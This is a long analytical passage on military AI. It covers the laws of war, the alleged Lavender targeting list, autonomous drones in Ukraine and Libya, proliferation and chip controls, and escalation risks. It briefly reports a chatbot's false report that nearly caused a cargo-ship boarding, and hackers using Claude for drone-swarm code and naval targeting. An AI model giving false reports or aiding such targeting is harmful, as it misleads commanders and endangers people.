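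Most of the legal argument about military AI concerns humanitarian law, and much of it involves the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body that helps victims of war and promotes the rules that protect them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) is the ICRC's fullest statement of its views.

### Distinction

Armed forces must distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. A soldier who aims a rifle applies this rule to one target at one moment. An autonomous weapon strikes whatever matches its "target profile", such as the shape, speed or heat of a certain type of vehicle, so the person who activates it does not know what it will hit or exactly when.

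The ICRC concludes that a commander who uses an autonomous weapon must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active. A commander can plausibly meet that standard when sending a drone to search two square kilometres of empty desert for twenty minutes, but not when sending the same drone over a town for a day, because too much will change after take-off.

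Whether an AI weapon can be used lawfully depends greatly on the target. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature and remain so from one hour to the next. A hotel becomes a military objective when troops move into it and normally stops being one when they leave. The ICRC notes that a weapon built to recognise an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one built to find utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may hit civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

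It is even harder for an AI weapon to identify which people it may lawfully attack. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but loses that protection if the aim is to help the enemy, and a camera cannot show the motive. There is also no agreed gesture of surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as a surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier becomes protected within seconds of being hit. A large swarm that could not recognise who is protected might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis.

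Software might also make distinction easier. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* suggests tools that recognise protective emblems, such as the red cross, or warn troops that civilians are nearby. An uncrewed vehicle can also wait longer for a clearer view because the delay endangers nobody aboard, though it will do so only if its owner has programmed it to.

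### Proportionality and precautions

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Lawyers judge a commander by what was reasonably foreseeable when the attack began, not by how many people died.

Computers can help with one half of this comparison, estimating civilian harm. Some armed forces already use them to estimate how many civilians a given bomb would kill, and AI could improve these estimates with more recent data about who is in a building. Foreseeable indirect harm also counts, such as deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts its electricity. But no formula can determine how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. A program that appears to do so is only applying a ratio that somebody chose earlier, perhaps for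 a different battle.

States also disagree about how much of a battle to consider when weighing harm against military advantage. Several Western governments compare the harm with the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, and the ICRC partly accepts this. If drones destroy several radars to open a path through an air defence system, the attacker may judge each strike in light of that larger aim. But an attacker whose drone roams for hours hitting whatever it finds must justify each strike separately.

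The duty to take precautions requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible, given military and humanitarian considerations, so a more capable military must do more. An army that has software for spotting civilians may therefore break the law by attacking without using it, even where the same attack would be lawful for an army that lacks the software.

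Speed makes precautions harder to take, because an officer cannot call off an attack that ends before they can react. The ICRC argues that a commander cannot use an autonomous weapon's speed as an excuse for failing to take precautions, and may have to choose a slower weapon if that would let a person intervene in time. An army could use the time that fast software saves for more checks, but in practice it may use that time to find more targets.

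### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. China and Russia are parties. The United States is not, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

A legal reviewer can assess an ordinary shell by its fragments and blast radius, but reviewing an autonomous weapon means assessing its behaviour, so lawyers need trial results and engineers who can explain them. The ICRC maintains that if nobody can understand, predict or explain what a weapon will do, using it is "tantamount to blind firing" and therefore unlawful. Taken literally, this standard would rule out many neural networks, because engineers can measure their results but not fully explain them. Supporters of such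 weapons would reply that nobody can fully explain a soldier's split-second decision either, and that a measured failure rate should be enough.

The ICRC also calls for a new review whenever a modification changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. If a manufacturer updated a drone's recognition software every two weeks and each review took three months, the lawyers would always be about six versions behind. They could review a range of permitted changes in advance, or require each update to pass automatic tests, but either method would make them more dependent on the engineers.

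The legal duty to review new weapons may not cover decision-support systems, because software that only recommends targets is not obviously a weapon. The ICRC says states should review such software wherever it affects the use of weapons. This would close a large gap, since software that recommends targets can cause as much harm as the weapons used to strike them.

One advantage of AI for reviewers is that they can run the same program on 10,000 recorded scenes and count its errors, which they could never do with a platoon. But each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish anything about the results.

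### Who answers for an unlawful attack

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual meant to break the law, and using AI changes little about this. If a navy's autonomous boat unlawfully kills civilians in a war, the state that sent it owes reparation and cannot avoid this by blaming the manufacturer. Such claims are hard to enforce because few courts can hear them without the state's consent.

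Individual guilt is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* notes that serious violations of the laws of war are war crimes if a person commits them with criminal intent. Suppose a program labels a schoolteacher a militant and an officer approves the strike after a glance. The officer may have been careless without intending to kill a civilian. The programmer may have written the code years earlier in another country. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes by subordinates, but a faulty program is not a subordinate and its error is not a crime. All three people may have contributed to the death without the criminal intent that a war crime requires.

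Critics call this an accountability gap, though it existed before AI. No member of the crew of the USS Vincennes faced a court martial for shooting down the Iranian airliner in 1988, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. AI may widen the gap by dividing a decision among more people. It could also narrow the gap, because a targeting system can record what an officer saw, for how long, and what the program left out. An officer who kept approving targets while knowing that many were wrong would find it hard to plead an honest mistake, but the records belong to the armed force under suspicion.

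### Lavender

The best-known test of these rules is Lavender, software that Israel allegedly used in Gaza to list suspected militants. The allegation comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers said that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how closely they matched the characteristics of known militants, and that at one point it listed as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024), which could not verify the account, reports that the data behind the scores included some civil defence workers. In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one source describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, that figure came from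 checking a random sample of the results.

Two more allegations concern people near the target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) cites a claim that the army allowed 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking operative. The Conversation describes a second program, Where's Daddy?, which allegedly alerted the army when a listed person returned home, often with family there.

Israel rejected the central claim, saying that its military "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The full reply, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), also says that officers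 assess the expected civilian harm for each target.

Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A database that cross-references sources can produce a ranked list, and tired analysts may not have followed a rule to check each name. But Lavender cannot have been only a reference tool if it assigned scores that marked people as militants. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a London defence institute, says that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests AI was used more for speed than for accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which risked violating the rule of distinction.

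### What a 10 per cent error rate shows

If the allegations are true and 10 per cent of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes. That is alarming, but it does not by itself establish how many attacks were unlawful, because being on the list did not necessarily mean being bombed. The law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify each target, but no treaty sets a maximum error rate. Nobody has published the error rate of Israeli analysts working without the software for comparison.

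The figure may also understate the legal problem, depending on what counted as a correct answer. If reviewers checked the sample for ties to Hamas, they might have counted a clerk in its civil administration as a success, though humanitarian law would ordinarily treat that clerk as a civilian. A program that is 90 per cent accurate at identifying people with ties to Hamas can therefore be much less accurate at identifying people whom an army may lawfully attack.

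The 20-second checks are more damaging than the 10 per cent error rate. Checking 37,000 names at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 working days. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 analysts could finish in the same 26 days. Some targets need far more than ten minutes, and urgent ones may allow less. Still, a large army at war could probably have spared 30 analysts, so a claim that longer checks were not feasible would need a good explanation.

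The alleged allowance for bystanders could matter more than either number. If 1,000 strikes each killed one listed person and 15 bystanders, and 10 per cent of the listed people were civilians, 15,100 civilians would die in all. A program that made no errors would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and 1,600 of those deaths. Halving the number of bystanders killed in each strike would prevent 7,500. The real figures were certainly messier, but people set such an allowance, and better software would not correct it. A fixed allowance is also hard to reconcile with a rule that requires commanders to weigh the harm and advantage of each attack.

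### Ukraine and the cargo ship

Lavender was a distinct program that people could argue about, but in the wars of 2025 and 2026 it is often hard to establish what AI did in a particular attack. For example, Ukrainian drones can carry modules that take over when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Under the ICRC's definition, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if it stays locked on to a target the pilot has already chosen, but it is one if the link fails earlier and the software picks the target. An investigator who finds the wreckage will rarely know which happened.

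AI's role is clearer in CNN's account of a Chinese cargo ship that American forces nearly boarded because of a chatbot's false report. A senior analyst reread the chatbot's report, which is the kind of verification that the duty of precautions requires before an attack, but this happened only after aircraft had taken off and should have happened sooner.

### Whether existing law is enough

Almost every government agrees that humanitarian law already applies to military AI. The UN General Assembly affirmed this in Resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the subject. Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons also need new, binding rules.

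The ICRC says autonomous weapons need new rules because states disagree about what the existing ones require. States can all endorse "human judgement" while one takes it to mean approving each strike and another takes it to mean deciding to launch a swarm. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, and with limits on time, area and number of strikes. Wherever feasible, a person would supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that when the UN Secretary-General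 and the ICRC's president renewed their appeal for a treaty in August, they noted that even arms manufacturers had asked for more clarity.

History supports acting early. States restricted landmines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996 and banned anti-personnel mines a year later, after mines had maimed people for decades. By contrast, they banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle. The mine ban also shows the limits of such treaties. The United States, China and Russia never joined it. In 2025, five of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept its mines.

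The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, argue that the existing rules were written on the assumption that a person would decide on each attack. Many of these states could not match the great powers in an arms race, so they have a strategic interest in restraint as well as a humanitarian one.

The United States prefers voluntary norms, such as its own Political Declaration. It argues that existing law binds commanders whatever weapon they use, and that premature bans could block technology that saves civilians. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, it gave better target identification and munitions that deactivate themselves as examples. Such technology could plausibly save civilians, but only if armies use it for that purpose. The argument is also a weak defense of weapons whose effects nobody can predict, which the ICRC's proposal would ban.

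Russia likewise argues that existing law suffices, and insists that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It also says that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than human operators. Russia is fighting a war in which drones are central, so it would be among the first to be hurt by new limits, and it cannot expect Ukraine's supporters to interpret vague rules in its favour.

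China takes a middle position. At the UN talks in 2018, it warned that autonomous weapons would make war cheaper for their users, and therefore more frequent, and could not reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also wants to protect civilian uses of the technology. Because China defines the weapons it would ban narrowly, it can side with the treaty's supporters without giving up much that its forces might want.

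The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, while Russia voted against them and China abstained. In 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against one.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In November 2026 they met in Geneva to review the convention and decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

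A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened in the final days. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that Russia objected to the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate reportedly claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting negotiations of any kind. Overnight, the planned "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still referred to negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, it mentioned neither negotiating nor "prohibitions and restrictions", and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

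A group of governmental experts will do this work in 2027 and 2028. JURIST reports that states will wait until the drafting is finished to decide whether the text should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, but Russia and the United States can each still block a binding protocol. By one campaign's count, 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. They could draft a treaty outside these talks, as other states did for anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would probably influence manufacturers and smaller armies first, and it would bind the three powers whose autonomous weapons matter most to nuclear stability only if they joined.

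### Lawful attacks that could start a nuclear war

A lawful attack can still undermine stability between great powers. Suppose that during a conventional war, one nuclear power sends autonomous drones against a rival's early warning radar on an Arctic coast. The radar is a military objective by nature, no civilians are near it, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. The attack could comply with every rule of humanitarian law, but it would also blind the rival to incoming missiles and might convince its leaders that a nuclear strike was on the way.

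The treaty the ICRC proposes would not necessarily prevent this attack. It would steer autonomous weapons towards radars, warships and submarines in places without civilians, because mistakes about such targets are least likely to kill civilians. Some of these are also among the targets a nuclear power most fears losing. An underwater drone that hunted missile submarines in the open ocean could satisfy most of the proposed limits. The proportionality rule adds little protection, because lawyers do not usually count an enemy's possible retaliation as incidental harm from the original attack. The ICRC is trying to protect people from the effects of war, and a treaty can do this well without protecting the nuclear balance.

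A use of AI in war can also be unlawful without threatening stability between great powers. In a war between two states without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, an army might bomb a market on the recommendation of a carelessly designed AI program. The attack could be a war crime, but it would not make the forces of the United States, China or Russia more vulnerable.

Mass civilian harm can still widen a war. The Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying it was supporting the Palestinians in Gaza, and two months later American and British aircraft were bombing Yemen. The Houthis had motives of their own, and nobody can say how much of the harm in Gaza was due to software. Neither Russia nor China entered the fighting. Unlawful killing can therefore lead to a wider war, but whether it does depends on what other governments and armed groups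 choose to do.

The law may contribute most directly to stability through its more routine requirements. If lawyers refuse to approve a weapon without evidence of how it behaves, engineers have a reason to test it even when commanders are in a hurry. Rules on recall and deactivation would also help to stop a machine that has lost contact with its base. States accepted a version of this idea in 1907, when they agreed that drifting naval mines must become harmless within an hour after their owner loses control of them. A similar rule for uncrewed boats would protect merchant crews and make the boats less likely to keep fighting after a ceasefire.

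## Proliferation: who else obtains military AI

A rule that lost boats must switch themselves off works only if every owner of such boats follows it, and the number of owners is growing. Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to more states or to armed groups. With AI, the word covers three different developments. More states may obtain AI-enabled weapons, such as drones that find their own targets; armed groups may obtain the same weapons; and AI may help states or armed groups make biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

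Puscas distinguishes the spread of autonomous weapons from AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction, but has no separate heading for armed groups. Whether a state or an armed group obtains military AI matters for stability between great powers. A rival can threaten a state with retaliation because the state has cities and an army to lose. An armed group may have neither, and some groups would welcome a war between the governments they are fighting.

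AI can help people make other weapons by giving them advice or code. A hacker needs little else, but someone who wants a biological or chemical weapon also needs materials, equipment and hands-on experience. A model cannot supply these, though it may make up for some inexperience. Brookings lists AI-enabled cyber and biological risks among the concerns that Americans and Chinese share, and neither government has anything to gain from a third party obtaining a pathogen. The great powers could probably cooperate more easily on this kind of proliferation than on any other.

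### What copies and what does not

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, more than 80 years after the first test, partly because the material is scarce. Inspectors treat 25 kg of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. Producing it takes a large plant, and if someone steals it, the owner can find out by weighing what is left. A trained AI model is a file. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training), stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so the owner cannot detect a theft by checking whether anything is missing.

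*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) gives the example of the American Reaper drone, which a pilot flies remotely. A Reaper that flew itself would differ only in its software. Training such software can take a lot of computing power, but running it takes far less, so a chip shortage hinders a country developing the software more than one copying it. Secrecy also gives limited protection. Horowitz points out in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power* that rivals learn something useful just from knowing that an algorithm for a task exists.

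The rest of a weapon is harder to copy. A drone has to carry its own computer, which adds weight and cost and drains the battery. The Kyiv Independent reports that hardware limits are holding back Ukraine's attempts to make drone swarms autonomous. Data also goes out of date, because enemies change their vehicles and camouflage. The Russian company Kronshtadt offers equipment that retrains a drone's recognition software on the user's own footage, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A buyer that isn't at war would have little combat footage to use. Trained people are also scarce. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, and many of its operators already train at private drone schools, which update their courses faster than the army does.

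### Having a model and having a capability

Before the current wave of AI, Horowitz proposed a general explanation for such obstacles, called adoption capacity theory, in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The theory holds that a state adopting a new way of fighting needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. The money required depends on the unit cost and on whether civilians also want the technology, since commercial demand pays for research and spreads the results. The strain on the organisation depends on how much the new method disrupts what the force sees as its main job, and on whose careers suffer.

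The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it led the world in battleships and used carriers mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier was a floating airfield, and overtook the British. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carriers and failed. Countries also differed in how well they used cheaper technologies. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the middle of the nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move an army quickly.

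Applied to AI, the theory gives different forecasts for different uses.

| Use | Money needed | Strain on the organisation | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that sorts drone footage | Low, because similar commercial programs exist | Low | It spreads fast and changes the balance of power little |
| Swarms of cheap drones in place of crewed fighters | Moderate | High, because pilots lose status | It spreads unevenly, and a newcomer may overtake a leader |
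| Software that coordinates a whole battle | High, with little commercial research to borrow | High | It spreads slowly, and the first to succeed keeps an advantage |

Kronshtadt's history fits the theory. In 2021 the company presented a combat drone that was supposed to command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. Two years later it turned to another manufacturer for the swarm software, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. CSIS found no evidence that the swarm had ever reached the battlefield. Russia has done better with simple drones that volunteers and civilian engineers built in garages. The state paid to mass-produce these drones once they had worked at the front.

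The theory explains who can fight well with a new technology, but an armed group that wants only to cause one alarming incident needs much less money and almost no organisation.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In early June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. By September 2026, both had fielded semi-autonomous drones. McAuliffe (2026) considered it plausible in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones would be operating within a few years.

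A few fully autonomous weapons may already have been operating. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured Russian V2U drones found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no radio or other parts an operator would need to control the drone in flight. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and kept using it even though it killed or injured civilians. The missing radio is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets, since a technician could have loaded a location before take-off. CSIS infers that they did choose targets from how they behaved over the battlefield, which is harder to interpret.

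Ukraine may have done the same thing earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. If so, it was a test that did not become normal practice. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that people still play a critical part in decisions to attack.

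On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator. Russia has also been sending jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, and analysts suspect that it is using these raids to train and calibrate autonomous systems with data that other armies lack.

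The technology has already changed hands in several ways. Russia could not make enough attack drones at first, so it got help from Iran. Russia and Ukraine can each study the wreckage of the other's weapons. Espionage is another route. Hackers linked to Russia used Anthropic's model Claude in a campaign against Ukrainian government agencies and drone makers, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026). Armed groups could use some of the same routes, and several already fly commercial drones. There is little public evidence that any of them has used a weapon that picks its own targets.

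### What the UN panel found in Libya

The most often cited case comes from Libya. In 2020 the UN-recognised Government of National Accord drove back the forces of Khalifa Haftar with Turkish help. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that remotely piloted drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target. The panel said users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator.

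The panel found that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2 in breach of a UN arms embargo. Newspapers reported that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time, but the panel did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes. The panel's wording joins two kinds of drone with "or", which leaves open which kind made any given attack. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints an article in which two specialists disagree. Zachary Kallenborn thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones used machine learning in the attacks. Jack McDonald replied that nobody knew whether they had flown in autonomous mode, and that long-range missiles and howitzers had fired in the same battle. Better forensic work might not have settled the question, because a Kargu-2 looks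 the same whether or not it is in autonomous mode.

Libya is better evidence that adoption capacity matters. The government already had Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones before the campaign in western Libya, but Haftar's air defences shot them down easily and he controlled most of the sky. Turkey then sent frigates, air defence systems, jammers and military advisers. With this support, the TB2s helped the government win the campaign. It had needed another state's organisation to use its drones well.

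In May 2020, during the same war, government forces captured a Russian-made Pantsir air defence system, which then passed to an armed group in the town of Zuwarah. After negotiations, it went to an airport under Turkish protection to prevent accidental use, and the United States later took it out of the country. Negotiation and removal were possible because a Pantsir is a large vehicle, and they would not have worked for a program that the group had already copied.

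### Models that anyone can download

Some companies publish the weights of their models, meaning the trained parameters, so that anyone can download a model, run it privately and adapt it. Russia has too little computing power to compete with the United States and China at the frontier. CSIS found that Russian developers instead adapt foreign open-weight models for government and military use, including Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. The companies that made these models cannot see how the developers use them and cannot withdraw them.

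The best of these models are not far behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best public closed models by about three months, and that the best American open model trailed them by about six. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The two estimates use different measures, and both leave out the stronger models that companies keep to themselves.

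A government that denies an enemy the newest closed model may gain only a few months before the enemy can download one as good. Even six months can be valuable for cyber defence, because defenders can use the better model first. The gap hardly matters for drones. A program that recognises a lorry from the air is small and far less advanced than a frontier model, and a quadcopter could not carry the rack of expensive chips that a trillion-parameter model needs.

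### Controls on chips and models

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the proceeds. The export controls are aimed mainly at the large clusters that train and run big models. Chinese companies are still no more than a few months behind the frontier, though the gap might be smaller without the controls.

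Export controls do much less to limit the spread of drones. CSIS examined records of 705 AI-related parts from Russian uncrewed systems. American companies accounted for about 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, and China supplied less than 9 per cent of all the parts. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which pass through many resellers. The figures show that parts reach Russia despite sanctions, but not how effective the sanctions are overall, because nobody can count the drones that Russia failed to build for lack of parts. Even much larger goods are hard to control. The UN panel on Libya traced one cargo aircraft that went through three operators and three national registries in 18 months.

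China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The rules will not affect models that people have already downloaded. But because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the rules could slow the spread of future models more than any American rule, depending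 on how strictly officials apply them.

Suppliers can also refuse customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, some involving conventional weapons. A Russian group used Anthropic's coding tool to write and test software for a swarm of autonomous attack drones, according to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026). Basu (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that an operation linked to Iran used Anthropic's Claude to help target American naval forces. In *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, Trevithick (2026) expects more such misuse because the safeguards did not stop users from getting started.

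When a company closes an account, the user loses access to the model but keeps any work already done. The Russian developers were saving their software to project files as they went, and they could continue with an open-weight model. Anthropic's cases also include illicit distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy some of its abilities without stealing the model itself. A company can report only the misuse it detects, so readers can't tell from its list how much it missed.

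### Chips that report on their own use

Another proposal is to build verification into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips with an extra processor, inside a tamper-resistant casing, that could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block certain uses. Rivals would have to trust the design, so they might develop it together, or each bloc could supply its own processor and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. An international body would monitor the factories, keep a register of chips and data centres, and take apart a sample of the finished products.

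Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in 1,000. This would be much better at detecting secret training than at preventing a leak. If a state had secretly altered n devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and 95 per cent for 3,000, so a state would struggle to hide a large cluster even without the other safeguards. But Aarne and Petrie also warn that compromising a single device might be enough to steal a powerful model, and sampling would catch a single device only 0.1 per cent of the time.

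It also remains a proposal, and many powerful chips already exist without the extra processor. It would not cover small amounts of computing power, so it would not affect a drone that runs on commercial electronics. It might help the United States and China verify an agreement about their largest models, which is worth having but does little about armed groups.

### A third party starts the war

Cold War strategists worried about catalytic war, in which a third party provokes a war between two nuclear powers, perhaps by attacking one and making the other look responsible. AI could help the third party clone a voice, fake a video, carry out a cyber intrusion or operate an uncrewed boat of a common type.

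Deceptions of this kind have temporarily fooled people even without AI. In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks in Mumbai, a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert before it learned that the call was a hoax. In 2018, hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Investigators had time to see through the clues, and the United States later charged Russian intelligence officers. In a crisis, investigators may have to work much faster.

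Proliferation makes it easier to frame a rival, but it also weakens the evidence against the rival. In the earlier ramming example, an order and an accident each had a 1 per cent chance beforehand, so the injured government put the chance of an order at 50 per cent. If the government also sees a 1 per cent chance that a third party would stage such an incident, that figure falls to 33 per cent. If it does not know that anyone else owns such boats, the figure stays at 50 per cent. The most dangerous time may therefore be just after a third party has acquired a weapon and before the great powers have found out. Later, once everybody knows the boats are common, a real attacker can more easily deny responsibility.

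The mechanism is plausible and parts of it have happened, but no known case involves AI bringing two great powers close to war. The deception would also have to go undetected when checked, so it is most dangerous if leaders think they have only minutes to respond.

### An ally acts

An ally might instead draw a great power into a conflict by using weapons, software or intelligence that the power had supplied. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes how Ukraine fights using systems from Palantir and from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. If one of these systems helped Ukraine hit a target that Russia considered vital, Russia might hold the United States responsible.

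In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck Russian radars that warn of nuclear attack, which worried American officials. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent more than 100 small drones, hidden in lorries, against Russian bases for bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that AI had guided some of the drones after they lost their signal. The White House said that Trump had not known in advance. Russia did not attack the United States or use nuclear weapons after either operation.

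This route has the best evidence, since Ukraine, which has American support, has attacked parts of Russia's nuclear forces with drones. The outcome is only partly reassuring, because Russia knew who had sent the drones and the two countries had already been at war for years. A similar attack in the first days of a war over Taiwan might alarm Beijing far more.

A lender can keep some control over a borrowed system that depends on the lender's network. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused to extend Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack with uncrewed boats, because he feared escalation. A government that lends software as a service can likewise refuse particular uses. Once it has handed over a copy that runs without its network, it has to rely on the ally's judgement.

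### Export controls sharpen the rivalry

Measures against proliferation can also do harm, and there is good evidence that export controls provoke more controls. Chinese leaders can easily see American chip controls as an attempt to keep their country weak. China responded in 2023 by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use, and later restricted rare earths. China's October 2026 draft may be partly another step in the same contest, although the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

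The evidence that the controls lead towards war is much weaker. People who fear this often cite 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a few months later. Japan had almost no oil of its own, and its leaders watched their reserves shrink. China makes chips, though less advanced ones, and its best open models are close to the frontier, so it has no comparable deadline. Trump and Xi also still reached their agreement on military AI a month after Beijing published its draft. The pressure might become more serious if one country gained a long lead in AI and the other believed that only the controls kept it from catching up.

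## Which categories most directly affect stability between great powers

Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have limited time for military AI and must decide how to divide it among issues such as chip exports and missile warning. These issues pose different kinds of danger, and officials have no agreed method for comparing them, even within one government. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), which summarises a workshop, the United States had no known guidance or metrics for judging where AI belongs in nuclear command, or for comparing it with other changes that might work as well.

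### Three ways to rank a danger

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has produced one attempt at a method. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases. In the initiation phase, a system suffers a technical failure or a government decides to use one dangerously. In the action phase, the other state sees a boat turn or a missile fly but cannot see why. The effect phase is the harm to people, buildings, forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured state limits the damage, fights back or retaliates. If it responds with AI-enabled systems, those can also fail or provoke, and the cycle starts again.

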